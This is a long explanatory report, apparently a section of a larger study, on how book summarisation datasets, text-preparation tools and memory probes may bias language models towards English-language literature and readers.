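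Toury also thought that prestige affects translation. As Li and Pan (2026) summarise his hypothesis in *Correction*, a notice amending their study of English and Chinese translations, translators working from a less dominant language into a more prestigious one tend to standardise more and let less of the source language through. If he was right, translation in both directions favours English, because foreign novels become more conventional when translated into English, while English novels leave traces of English phrasing in other languages. Those traces would be evidence that English influences style, which is a much weaker claim than that it influences values.

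However, translation also spreads the work of other cultures. In a report published with the Institut Ramon Llull, the writers' association PEN says that all literatures "enrich one another" through translation, and calls for more translation into English. Without translators, BookSum would contain no literature from other languages, and even a fluent translation of Dostoyevsky is surely better than none.

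Readers also adopt translated books as their own. Dostoyevsky was among the UK's ten bestselling translated fiction authors in the first half of 2026, and buyers under 25 have made nearly two in five purchases of his books since 2023, according to NielsenIQ's *Universal stories, international voices* (2026). Norwegians who read Enid Blyton as children may likewise think of her books as part of a Norwegian childhood. Sales do not show that readers take on a book's values, but they make it harder to call every translation in a corpus foreign. Whether a developer should keep the translations depends on whether the model is meant to reflect what Norwegians read or what they have written.

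Either developer would need to know which books are translations and from which language, and most training collections, like Project Gutenberg and the Harvard release, do not record this. Library catalogues would help only partly, because cataloguers often leave out the original language or even the fact that a book is a translation, and records can be inconsistent even within a single large library. Király has been working with a student on a program that estimates how likely a catalogue record is to describe a translation. Such a tool could help separate translations from originals in a collection like Harvard's, but it would not show which translations came from English.

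## How book summarisation datasets were assembled

To build a book summarisation dataset, researchers need the full text of each book and a summary written by a person. Most teams have looked for both online, where books are usually free only after their copyright expires, and summaries exist only for books that somebody thought worth summarising. A book from a literature with few digitised texts or few online summaries can therefore be left out of a dataset without anyone deciding to exclude it.

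### BookSum and the school reading list

In 2007, Mihalcea and Ceylan matched 50 Project Gutenberg books with summaries from online study guides, which explain set texts to students. Kryściński and colleagues built BookSum the same way on a larger scale. They took plays, stories and novels from the US edition of Project Gutenberg, and summaries from archived copies of study-guide websites such as SparkNotes, CliffsNotes, Shmoop and GradeSaver. They matched the books to the summaries by title, checked the authors' names and ended up with 217 titles.

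Publishers write study guides for books that students have to write essays about. BookSum includes *The Federalist Papers*, a set of 18th-century essays in favour of the US Constitution. They have no plot, but many American students study them. A translated Japanese novel on Project Gutenberg would be included only if enough English-speaking students read it to make a guide worthwhile.

BookSum also gives extra weight to the most-taught books. Each pairing of a book with a summary is one example, so the 217 titles produce 405 book-level examples, and the first chapter of *Sense and Sensibility* has at least six summaries. A score averaged over all the pairs would count a popular set text several times. (Scirè and colleagues mistake the 405 pairs for 405 books when they call their own dataset about 12 times larger than BookSum.)

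Kryściński and colleagues break BookSum's titles down by genre but not by original language, and their code repository keeps a separate list of links for each study-guide site. A later dataset gives a rough idea of the mix of original languages. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine summaries of 150 novels, some of them from BookSum. They found 80 by searching English Wikipedia for pages that had a plot section and the same title as an English-language text on Project Gutenberg, then added 70 from BookSum and from books newly out of copyright. They say they included all the BookSum novels they had missed, but their list lacks *Sense and Sensibility*, which is in BookSum, so it can't stand in for BookSum's own list.

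Hicke and colleagues say in their ethics statement that the dataset only considers novels written in English, but 21 of the 150 (14%) are translations, including Kafka's *Metamorphosis* and Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. Judging by who wrote them, 13 were translated from French (four of them by Jules Verne), four from German, three from Russian and one from Spanish. Hicke and colleagues probably went by the language of the Gutenberg text, an easy mistake because the catalogue does not record the original language.

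### Books chosen for OpenAI and NarrativeQA

NarrativeQA, from 2017, is an English-only dataset of 783 books and 789 film scripts with Wikipedia summaries, according to Scirè and colleagues. Its makers intended it mainly for testing whether models can answer questions about a story, though researchers can also use it for summarisation. The question writers worked from the summaries, not the books, so they would not have asked about scenes the summaries left out.

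OpenAI could choose books more freely because it paid people to write summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on a subset of the books it had already seen in pretraining. Any lean towards English literature in GPT-3's pretraining books could therefore have carried over into the fine-tuning. They describe the subset as primarily fiction, averaging over 100,000 words per book, and they asked their workers to skip anything that wasn't a narrative. They preferred fiction because they thought it was the hardest kind of book to summarise.

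To test the model on books that GPT-3 could not have seen, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020 on Goodreads, an English-language website where readers rate books. These included Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. Two people read and summarised each book. Choosing new books was a good way to prevent the model from relying on memory, but the selection reflected the tastes of one website's users instead of those of English teachers.

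The model summarised short passages, then repeatedly combined and summarised the results until it had one summary of the whole book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The human raters might well have accepted this summary, because they judged each partial summary against the text the model had received.

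A marriage proposal is a reasonable guess in an English novel of that period. Similar guesses could be more misleading in a book from a tradition whose conventions the model has learned less well, although Wu and colleagues did not test this.

### How Echoes matched books with Wikipedia

Scirè and colleagues started from Project Gutenberg too, but found that it had very few books in other languages and very few translations of English books. They therefore added texts from Wikisource, a sister project of Wikipedia where volunteers post out-of-copyright works. They built the main part of the dataset, Echo-Wiki, in these steps:

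1. Collect all the available books from Project Gutenberg, and texts from the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish editions of Wikisource.
2. Search Wikipedia in the same five languages for pages that link to one of these texts.
3. Keep a page only if its title closely matches the book's title and its introduction mentions the author's surname.
4. If a book still has several pages, remove those about films, plays and other adaptations.
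5. Ask native speakers to list section headings that contain only plot, such as "plot summary" in English or *Handlung* in German, and use the text under those headings as the reference summary.
6. Follow Wikipedia's links between languages to group translations and summaries of the same book.

A book passes through these steps only if one volunteer has posted the text, another has written a Wikipedia page with a plot section, and somebody has linked the two. An Italian novel whose page covers only its history and critical reception would be left out. The list of headings may also favour English, since it has more than twenty in English and only four in German, though German editors may use fewer different headings.

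Scirè and colleagues point out that Wikisource would allow the method to cover more languages, but they chose to begin with five that already have plenty of text and tools, and left the rest for later. Echoes therefore lacks Russian and Chinese books mostly because of that decision, not because the texts were unavailable.

"Echoes from Alexandria" warns that "the majority of books" are in English, but does not specify how they were counted. English has just over half the entries in Echo-XSum, which has very short summaries, and just under half in Echo-Wiki, the two parts of the dataset that cover several languages. Because the English books are longer on average, English has a larger share of the text than of the entries. Multiplying the number of entries by their average length gives about 199 million English tokens out of 378 million in Echo-Wiki, or 52.6%, and 57.1% in Echo-XSum. English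 is therefore the majority of the text in both, which is arguably what matters for a model trained on it.

The other half of the warning, that many translations are from English, is harder to check because the paper gives no number. Grouping the versions of a book doesn't show which one is the original.

Going by average lengths, Echo-Wiki has one token of summary for about every 123 tokens of book in English, and one for every 88 in the other four languages combined. The non-English reference summaries are therefore more detailed relative to the length of the book, and a system that writes equally brief summaries in every language would leave out more of what the French or German references contain.

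### Chinese novels

Researchers have also built datasets from Chinese novels, but chose the books very differently. For *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) collected 103 books from the Chinese internet, many of them novels serialised online. To avoid books that were already in models' training data, they asked a Chinese model, Qwen2-72B, to summarise random chapters. If the model identified the book and added information that wasn't in the chapter, they removed the book. This left 76 books, from which they took 695 samples, each about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens long.

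The Chinese books are therefore mostly obscure, and many are recent, while the English books in BookSum are old and famous. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) favours famous books even more. Two literature experts chose widely known works that they could be sure were in models' training data, and used English translations of foreign ones such as *Don Quixote* and *Crime and Punishment*. If a model did better on either of these English sets than on CNNSum, the reason could equally be the language or the books' fame.

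*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether systems can detect hallucinations in summaries, using 29 Chinese books and English chapters from BookSum. The summaries of the Chinese books were newly commissioned, while those of the English chapters are BookSum's study guides. A difference between the Chinese and English results could therefore come from the summaries as well as from the novels.

A dataset in Chinese doesn't have to contain Chinese literature. *CLongEval* (2024) is a Chinese benchmark with 7,267 test items, and one of its seven tasks is to summarise long stories. According to Wei and colleagues, this task reuses BookSum. A developer could therefore be using books from English-language reading lists to measure how well a model summarises stories in Chinese.

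CNNSum and *LongNovel* also required books to have a coherent plot. Wei and colleagues removed story collections and books without a main storyline because they wanted to test whether models could connect distant parts of a text. This rule suits their purpose, but it would probably exclude a book like *The Scholars*, an 18th-century Chinese classic that moves from one set of characters to another. Even a dataset made up entirely of Chinese books could therefore leave out this Chinese form of storytelling.

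None of these datasets has texts in Arabic or in an African or South Asian language.

### Who decides what a story is about

The choice of summaries also matters for bias, though it gets less attention than the choice of books. A novel has thousands of events, and whoever writes the reference summary decides which of them a good summary should contain. A system whose summary covers other events will get a lower ROUGE score, even if everything in it is true.

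| Dataset | Who wrote the reference summaries | How they were selected or written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookSum | Writers for study-guide websites | The team deleted analysis and commentary | Kryściński and colleagues |
| Echo-Wiki | Wikipedia editors | The team kept only sections with plot headings | Scirè and colleagues |
| Echo-XSum | Wikipedia editors | One linguist picked passages from each page's introduction, spending about five minutes on each | Scirè and colleagues |
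| OpenAI's 40 test books | Two paid readers per book | Both read the whole book | Wu and colleagues |
| CNNSum | 23 experts | They merged chapter synopses written by language models | Wei and colleagues |
| LongNovel, Chinese books | 16 annotators | One drafted each summary and two others revised it | *LongNovel* |
| CLongEval, long stories | GPT-4 | The model generated them | *CLongEval* |

Kryściński and colleagues print the openings of six study-guide summaries of the first chapter of *Sense and Sensibility*. All six mainly cover the Dashwood family tree and the estate. Austen's first paragraph describes how Henry Dashwood and his wife looked after the estate's elderly owner out of "goodness of heart", but only the CliffsNotes opening mentions this.

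The guides reasonably concentrate on the estate, because the inheritance sets up the rest of the plot. But a reader who cares more about duty to the old might summarise the chapter as the story of a family that looked after an elderly uncle and got less than it deserved. That summary would be accurate but would share fewer words with most of the six references. Adding more references would help only if they came from different kinds of readers, and all six of these are for students reading in English.

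Wikipedia summaries depend less on any one person's reading. The pages behind Echo-Wiki had an average of 221 editors and 421 revisions, which Scirè and colleagues take as a sign of quality. These figures are for whole pages, so many of the edits may not have touched the plot section. The editors also follow shared guidelines for plot summaries. Hicke and colleagues warn that such summaries may encode "a certain level of literacy", which developers could make the norm by training on them.

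Echo-FairySum, another part of Echoes, depends even more directly on the judgement of Wikipedia's editors. Master's students in Rome marked the important sentences in 197 English fairy tales and short stories. They could mark a sentence only if its information was also in the Wikipedia summary, even if they thought the editors had left out something important.

To produce CNNSum's reference summaries, commercial language models wrote a synopsis of each chapter, and the experts chose the key events from these synopses, returning to the novel when they found contradictions. An event that a model left out would probably not appear in the reference summary, however important a Chinese reader might find it. Wei and colleagues used several models to avoid relying too much on one, but this would not remove a bias that the models share. They also told the experts to stick to the plot and avoid subjective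 commentary, so a summary that explains what a novel is criticising would match the reference poorly.

BooookScore, a 2024 method by Chang and colleagues, rates the coherence of book-length summaries without comparing them with a human-written reference summary, according to Wei and colleagues. But it uses a model such as GPT-4 to score them, so the ratings depend on that model instead of on a study-guide writer's summary.

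### What human and machine summaries emphasise

Hicke and colleagues measured how selective summaries are. They split the Wikipedia summary of each of their 150 novels into sentences and had a language model decide which chapters each sentence describes. A chapter that matches many sentences is one the summary emphasises. They then did the same for 5,400 summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model summarised every novel four times, with or without the full text and with or without Wikipedia's guidelines.

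The human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, though they skipped 22% of the chapters. GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, and the other seven models between 29% and 45%. Most of the models also emphasised endings more than the human summaries did. The average sentence in a human summary matched a point 54% of the way through the book, compared with 57% for models that had the full text. This gap is small, but GPT 5.4, for example, had a clear spike in sentences matching the last part of the book.

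The models were less like the human writers in this respect when they had the book. When they got only the title and author, their emphasis on the ending nearly disappeared, but they skipped 42% of the chapters, and 23% of their sentences matched no chapter, compared with 5% when they had the text. Some of the unmatched sentences were hallucinations, especially from the smaller models.

The model that did the matching scored 80 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both wrong and missed matches, when compared with two human experts on four novels. Small differences between summaries could therefore be matching errors. The study is still a useful baseline because it found that models and human editors emphasise different parts of a book even when most of the novels are well-known English ones. If a model's summary of a Chinese novel differed from a Chinese reader's, some of the difference would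 probably not be cultural.

The same method could test whether readers from different cultures disagree about what matters in a story. Researchers would match a novel's English and French Wikipedia summaries to its chapters and compare which chapters each group of editors emphasised. Echoes already groups summaries of the same book in up to five languages, so much of the material exists. However, these languages are all western European, and there may well be larger disagreements beyond them.

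## Tests of the tools that prepare book text

The warning from Scirè and colleagues applies to the tools that prepare a text as well as to the books. A tool can bias a corpus towards English if it damages or discards text in other languages more often than English text. Most of the available tests use news articles or single sentences instead of books.

### Text recognition

Traditional OCR programs mainly identify characters by their shapes. Many newer ones are vision-language models, which read an image of a page and write out its text much as a chatbot writes an answer. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026), in *GlotOCR Bench*, tested fourteen OCR systems on 158 writing systems, or scripts. They took real sentences, usually up to 100 per script, and made two images of each, one clean and one that looked like an aged document. For four of the OCR systems, the table gives the share of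 sentences in which each got no more than 5% of the characters wrong.

| System | Latin script | Nine other common scripts | 148 remaining scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2% | 39.7% | 0.3% |

The nine common scripts include Arabic, Cyrillic, Chinese and Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The averages in the last column understate accuracy for most readers, because they give Linear B, a Bronze Age script, the same weight as Ethiopic or Khmer, which millions of people use. A system could score about 7.7% by reading 11 of the 148 scripts perfectly and the rest not at all, so accuracy on some scripts still in use may be far above the average. The images show single sentences, not scanned pages. The two commercial models were a small version of Gemini and a model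 from 2025, so larger and newer ones may well do better.

When the systems fail, they tend to produce fluent-looking text in a script they handle better. A model may output Devanagari for Gujarati text and Arabic for Thaana, the script of the Maldives. A language detector could then label the Gujarati book as Hindi, and nobody would notice that a Gujarati book was missing. A milder version of the problem occurs in Latin script, where models often confuse the Icelandic letter þ with p.

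Part of the reason is that these models predict text partly from likely wording. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of Ancient Greek editions, scrambled the order of characters and words so that the text was no longer normal language. Accuracy fell more sharply for the newer systems than for traditional OCR. A newer system could read a standard English novel almost perfectly and still change an unusual name or a dialect spelling into a more familiar word.

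The Harvard text comes from Google's OCR, which neither study tested. Google's own quality score for the collection averages about 88, as does the score from the grading program that supports only 80 languages. Because so much of the collection is in English, these averages could easily hide poor results for Hindi or Armenian.

### Language labels and quality filters

The language detector that Cargnelutti and colleagues used counts sequences of three characters. *Sch*, for example, is much more common in German than in English. The detector compares the counts for a passage of up to 768 characters with profiles of 414 languages. The team chose it partly because many short sequences survive when OCR breaks a word in two.

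Lowry-Duda and colleagues used another program to label every paragraph. The main language of each book matched the earlier result in 98% of cases, and many of the mismatches were between similar languages such as Occitan and Catalan. Short passages caused more trouble. The team looked at paragraphs that occur more than once in the collection and checked whether each was in a book of the same language:

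| Label on the paragraph | In a book of that language, all lengths | In a book of that language, 200 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 99% |
| Portuguese | 57% | 82% |
| Danish | 44% | 87% |

Many of the short "Danish" and "Portuguese" paragraphs are really lists of Roman numerals, table headings or garbled text. A developer who collected everything with a Danish label would therefore pick up a lot of junk, while one who collected English would get very little. (A low figure isn't always an error. Only 61% of the longer Latin paragraphs are in Latin books, because scholars quote Latin in many languages.)

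Developers also filter out low-quality text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was a classifier trained to tell ordinary web pages from texts the company considered good, including books. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, applied it to US high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

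The study used only American newspapers, so it can't show how the filter treats writing from other countries. But it shows that a filter can favour one social group without anyone intending it. It also suggests that books could influence a model beyond their small share of its training text, because a filter given mostly English books as examples of good writing may keep web pages that resemble them.

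### Harvard's Enriched Text pipeline

Lowry-Duda and colleagues left such choices to the people who use the data. Their pipeline puts HTML-style tags around each paragraph to record its language, how predictable it is and whether it duplicates another paragraph. A developer can select only English prose, and a historian can select the Latin quotations in German books. An English-only filter would have deleted those quotations along with the rest of the non-English half of the collection. The resulting dataset has 217 billion tokens in 1.39 billion paragraphs.

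The predictability scores indicate roughly how much text minority languages would lose to a single cutoff. A cutoff of 2.03 bits per byte would remove about a quarter of the paragraphs from the 138 languages whose punctuation works roughly like that of English, but more than half from the other 112. Worse OCR may partly explain this gap. The cutoff would also remove more from old books, because the median score falls from about 2.5 for 17th-century books to 1.0 for mid-20th-century ones.

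Dividing by bytes doesn't make the scores fully comparable either. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for most Latin letters, two for Cyrillic and three for Devanagari. If a model predicted each letter equally well in both languages, Hindi would therefore get a lower score than English.

For users who don't want to choose, the release includes a plain version without duplicates or the highest- and lowest-scoring tenths of each book's paragraphs. Because the cutoffs are set for each book, every language loses about the same share. In an English novel, though, the high-scoring paragraphs removed could include dialect or a conversation in another language.

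Removing duplicates would lower the English share of paragraphs in the corpus from 52.5% to about 51%. About 8% of the English paragraphs repeat another paragraph, compared with 3% of the French and 0.6% of the Russian ones, probably because the library has so many English books and reprints.

Other steps need some information about each language. When a line ends with a hyphen, the software can join the two parts, keep the hyphen, or keep the hyphen and add a space. It picks the option whose letter sequences are most common in the language and in that book. It learns each language's sequences from up to 30 books in the collection. Only 82 of the 250 languages had 30 books, so it used every available book for the other 168. When a book's language is unknown, the software treats it as English. The book's own letter sequences should limit errors from either problem. Errors could still affect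 some languages more than others, since the software removes about 11 hyphens per page from Latin and Russian books and only 4.9 from English ones.

The software also deletes running headers and footers, the repeated titles at the edges of pages. It removed an average of 347 lines per English book, 86 per Arabic book and 8 per Mandarin book. Some of the difference may reflect how the books were printed, but the software was also less accurate in spot checks of vertical text, where OCR puts the headers in unexpected places. Mandarin books therefore probably keep more stray titles in the middle of sentences.

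The team trained a classifier to separate title pages and indexes from the main text in many languages, using sample pages written by an OpenAI model. For less common languages, the model often wrote pages with no real content, which the team discarded. The classifier was 97% accurate, apparently on the generated pages, so it may do worse on real books in less common languages.

### Splitting sentences and chapters

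Full stops mark abbreviations such as "Dr." and "U.S." as well as the ends of sentences. To split text into sentences, the Harvard pipeline uses Nupunkt for the 138 languages with roughly English-like punctuation, which cover 97.9% of the books. Nupunkt is a fast program that learns from the text which full stops belong to abbreviations. For the other 112 languages, including Chinese and Japanese, the pipeline uses SaT, a multilingual neural network.

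To divide the languages between the two programs, Lowry-Duda and colleagues ran both on up to ten random books in each language. They treated SaT's sentence boundaries as correct and gave Nupunkt an F1 score for how well it matched them. Languages that scored at least 0.6 went to Nupunkt. English scored close to this cutoff, so Nupunkt should handle all 138 languages about as well as it handles English. However, the score only measures agreement between the two programs. If SaT splits Zulu badly, a good score for Zulu means that Nupunkt makes many of the same mistakes.

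In small samples, SaT did better than Nupunkt in almost every language. The team would have used SaT's largest version for everything if computing time had not mattered. Because English gets Nupunkt, which takes less computing time, the 112 less English-like languages may get the better tool.

Splitting novels into chapters is harder across languages. Kryściński and colleagues used Chapterize, a program that searches English text for patterns such as "Chapter" followed by a number. It split many of BookSum's files only partly or not at all, so the team divided those by hand. It would do worse on a French novel with the heading *Chapitre* or a Chinese novel with headings in characters. A novel that comes out as one very long chapter is easy to notice, unlike a Gujarati book whose text comes out as plausible Devanagari.

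### Names and pronouns

A name recogniser labels the words in a text that refer to people, places and organisations. Developers have trained many English recognisers on British or American text. *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?* (Shan, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) tested widely used recognisers on English-language news from around the world. Every model trained on either of the two standard datasets did significantly worse on this news, in some cases by more than 10 points of F1. The drops were largest on news from Oceania and Africa, while the models did comparatively well on news from the Middle East and Asia.

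Most of the problem seems to come from the training data. When the team trained a recogniser on both the worldwide news and one of the standard datasets, it lost only 1 to 2 points on either test. This is good evidence that a more varied sample can fix a tool, but it comes from news, where journalists usually give full names and job titles, whereas a novelist may call a character "Auntie" throughout a book.

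To analyse a novel, a program must also work out who "she" and "he" refer to. BookNLP, a popular program for analysing English fiction, finds the characters and links names and pronouns to them. The study of worldwide news did not test this step. A fair test would run BookNLP on English novels from countries such as Nigeria, India and Britain, and compare its links with those made by readers who know the books. Translations would be worth testing too, since the name Andrea usually belongs to a man in an Italian novel and a woman in an English one.

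In an invented example, an English-language novel set in Nigeria has a heroine, Adaeze, who saves the village school. Her name appears 300 times, and the names of two other characters, Peter and Mrs Clark, appear 150 times each.

1. The recogniser finds 90% of the mentions of Peter and Mrs Clark, or 135 each. It finds only 30% of the mentions of Adaeze, or 90, and takes the rest for places or ordinary words.
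2. Another program links each "she" to a woman that the recogniser has found nearby. Many of Adaeze's actions now belong to Mrs Clark.
3. To shorten the book, the system keeps the sentences about the two characters with the most mentions, which are now Peter and Mrs Clark.
4. The summariser reads those sentences and writes, "Peter returns to his village and helps Mrs Clark save the school."

The summary reads well, and only somebody who knows the book would notice that Adaeze is missing. But a general drop of 10 points would not cause this. If the recogniser found 80% of her mentions, she would have 240 and still come first. The errors have to be concentrated on her name, which an average error rate would not show. Such a concentration is quite plausible, because a program that fails to recognise a name once may well fail on it throughout the book.

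### Matching summaries to passages

BookSum and Echoes both chose text using sentence encoders rather than name recognisers. These encoders turn a sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

Kryściński and colleagues tested six ways of measuring similarity to pair each sentence of a chapter summary with a paragraph of the book. They hired workers from English-speaking countries to judge the matches on 100 examples. A version of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, did best, with 78 matches judged at least somewhat related. Two other methods got 74, so its lead could be due to chance. The workers judged DistilRoBERTa's other 22 matches unrelated. At that rate, about 32,000 of BookSum's 146,532 paragraph pairs would be wrong.

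Even a related paragraph and summary can be poor training data. In one pair, the first paragraph of *Sense and Sensibility*, in which an old man lives happily with his nephew's family, is matched with a summary in which both men die. A model fine-tuned on many such pairs could learn to add events that its source text doesn't contain. An English tool produced this mismatch for an English classic, so poor matching isn't limited to other literatures. Kryściński and colleagues did not compare the error rates for translations and English originals.

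In Echoes, a DistilRoBERTa encoder decides what the summariser gets to read. For each sentence, the system calculates

score = σ(W × embedding + b)

where W and b are numbers that it learns during training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The sentences with the highest scores go to the summariser, and the rest of the book is left out. Adaeze could therefore disappear here too, if the sentences about her got low scores. Scirè and colleagues checked whether the encoder favoured the beginning or end of fairy tales and short stories, and found that it did not. The same check with stories from different countries would have tested part of their own warning.

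### Tokenisers

Developers usually build a tokeniser by merging the most frequent character sequences in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay split into several tokens.

The two Harvard teams measured this with a "tokenizability" score out of 100, which shows how close a text comes to 1.25 tokens per word with GPT-4o's tokeniser.

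| Language of the books | Original OCR text | After the 2025 clean-up | After the Enriched Text pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.05 | 97.02 | 97.65 |
| Spanish | 76.88 | 80.89 | 81.69 |
| French | 75.15 | 79.68 | 80.34 |
| German | 71.41 | 75.95 | 76.44 |
| Italian | 71.16 | 74.59 | 75.15 |
| All others | 64.56 | Not cleaned | 68.53 |

If the score is 1.25 divided by the number of tokens per word, English needs about 1.28 tokens per word and German 1.64. A 100,000-word novel would be 128,000 tokens in English and 164,000 in German. A system limited to 150,000 tokens could process the whole English novel but would have to omit almost a tenth of the German one. Many newer models can fit either version, but the German novel would still take more computation.

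Counting tokens per word exaggerates the gap between German and English, since German combines words that English writes separately. English averages roughly 3.9 characters per token and German 3.5, so German needs only about 11% more tokens for the same number of characters.

The table also shows that one tool widened a gap between languages. Cargnelutti and colleagues cleaned up line breaks, page numbers and headers only in the five most common languages, which raised English by 7 points but left the roughly 127,000 volumes in the remaining languages unchanged. The Enriched Text pipeline, which covers every language, then raised those volumes by 4 points and English by 0.6. Occitan, Persian and Arabic gained the most.

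Tokenisers can also improve over time. GPT-4o's tokeniser uses 10% fewer tokens than GPT-4's for the whole Harvard collection. But developers often reuse old ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 produces exactly the same count as GPT-4, 275,637,216,999 tokens, so it almost certainly has the same tokeniser. StableLM 2's preference for American spellings also came from a reused tokeniser.

### From a tool's errors to a model's bias

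A model trained on badly scanned Khmer books might be bad at Khmer without favouring English values. For a tool to cause cultural bias, its errors would have to affect some cultures' books more than others, survive the later steps and change what the model learns. Many errors probably don't change what it learns. If a name is spelled correctly a thousand times in the training text and wrongly fifty times, the model will most likely learn the correct spelling.

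The tests of individual tools don't measure how each tool's errors affect a model's book summaries. Kargaran and colleagues measured transcriptions, Shan and colleagues measured name labels, and Gururangan and colleagues measured which articles the filter scored higher. Lowry-Duda and colleagues compared text before and after cleaning but didn't train a language model on the result. Kryściński and colleagues did train summarisers, but only on the pairs that their encoder had matched, so the effect of the bad matches can't be separated from that of other factors. A direct test would train one model on raw OCR text and another on carefully corrected text of the same books, then compare their summaries of books from several literatures.

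Missing text is a more plausible cause of bias than misspelled text. If OCR can't read a script, the books in that script add nothing to a corpus. Kargaran and colleagues found that OCR accuracy for a script broadly follows how much text in that script the models were pretrained on. A lack of text could therefore lead to poor OCR, which would keep the books that could supply more text out of the next model's training data.

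Newer models make some of the tools unnecessary. Unlike the models first tested on BookSum, the models Hicke and colleagues tested in 2026 could take in a whole novel, so they didn't need a chapter splitter, a name recogniser or a sentence encoder. Models still need a tokeniser, and people building a training corpus still need their tools because nobody can check a million volumes by hand.

Removing a tool can also move its errors into the model. A vision-language model that reads page images directly may still turn Gujarati script into Devanagari. A model that reads the whole Nigerian novel may still give Adaeze less space than Peter in its summary. With no separate recogniser to test, that error would be visible only in the summary.

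## Tests of which books models remember

Developers of commercial models rarely reveal which books they trained on, so researchers look for evidence in what the models can recall. In a memory probe, researchers give a model a passage and ask for something it could hardly work out without having come across the book. In the simplest probe, the model has to name the book and its author. In a name cloze, researchers hide a character's name and the model has to fill it in. In prefix probing, the model gets the first half of a passage, and researchers measure how closely its continuation matches the second half.

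A correct answer doesn't prove that the developer trained on the whole book, because the model could have learned the passage from a website that quotes it. A wrong answer is even weaker evidence that the book was left out, since models don't memorise most of their training text.

### Recall of English-language fiction

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with name clozes, using 571 works of English-language fiction from 1749 to 2020. They took 100 short passages from each book, all containing one character's name and no other names, and removed the name for the models to fill in. In one passage, a man and his family carry seed-yams and machetes to the farm after heavy rain, and GPT-4 correctly filled in Okonkwo, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the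 task without looking anything up and got nothing right.

| Group of books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-4 recalled old classics about twelve times as well as fiction from outside the US and UK, but the classics are out of copyright and free online, while the other group dates from 1935 to 2020. The Pulitzer nominees are a fairer comparison because they are also fairly recent literary fiction. GPT-4 did only 0.6 percentage points better on them than on the fiction from outside the US and UK, and one novel recalled 55% of the time could raise the average of the 90 Pulitzer books by that much. GPT-4 seems to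 have recalled very little modern literary fiction from any country.

The passages may also have differed between groups. Chang and colleagues used BookNLP to find passages with a single name, so any errors it made on Nigerian or Indian names would have affected which passages they tested.

To see why GPT-4 recalled some books better than others, the researchers took ten passages from each book and counted exact matches online for ten consecutive words from each passage. They then calculated the rank correlation between recall and the number of matches. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For books published before 1928, it was between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on where they searched. For later books, it was between 0.21 and 0.41. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the recall and the matches, since people copy, quote and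 review popular books more.

LitCharts, which publishes study guides, was among the sites that most often had copyrighted passages. BookSum took its reference summaries from study-guide sites, so it probably over-represents novels that models remember well.

The results for BERT, an older model, are more clearly linked to a book collection. BERT got almost no names right in any book except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13% right. Chang and colleagues found that novel in BookCorpus, which was part of BERT's training text.

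They also made two equally long lists of names, one from the books GPT-4 recalled best and one from the books it recalled worst, and checked its wrong answers on all the other books against them. GPT-4 was about four times as likely to wrongly guess a name from the first list as from the second, assuming the reported logarithms are natural. This suggests that remembered books affect what a model writes about other books, although names from famous novels may also be more common in all kinds of text.

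Recall was still very uneven in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than GPT-4. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that the model reproduced at least 94% of four books almost word for word, while most attempts with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

### Recall across languages

*Speak, Memory* covered only English text. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognise English novels in other languages. They chose 20 novels, half of them out of copyright, with published translations in Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and matched passages across all four languages.

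They then used Microsoft Translator to translate the English passages into Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy. Searches of Google, Amazon, Goodreads and Open Library had found no translations of the books in these six languages, so the models had probably not been trained on any. The dataset has 3,154 passages in each of ten languages, or 31,540 in total. The models tested included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

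| Version of the passage | Named the book, average of all models | Same, with the character's name hidden | Named the book, GPT-4o | Filled in the hidden name, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 63.8% | 33.6% | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translation | 47.2% | 13.3% | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translation | 36.5% | 6.7% | 69.4% | 6.3% |

Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, which the models had probably not seen, so the models were not just good at guessing.

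The models may have trained directly on the published translations, so recognising them doesn't show that knowledge transfers from one language to another. All of these books are in the shadow library LibGen in both English and translation, and court documents suggest that Meta may have used LibGen to train Llama. The machine translations are much better evidence of transfer. A model that learned a novel in English or another widely used language can often recognise it in a machine translation into Sesotho.

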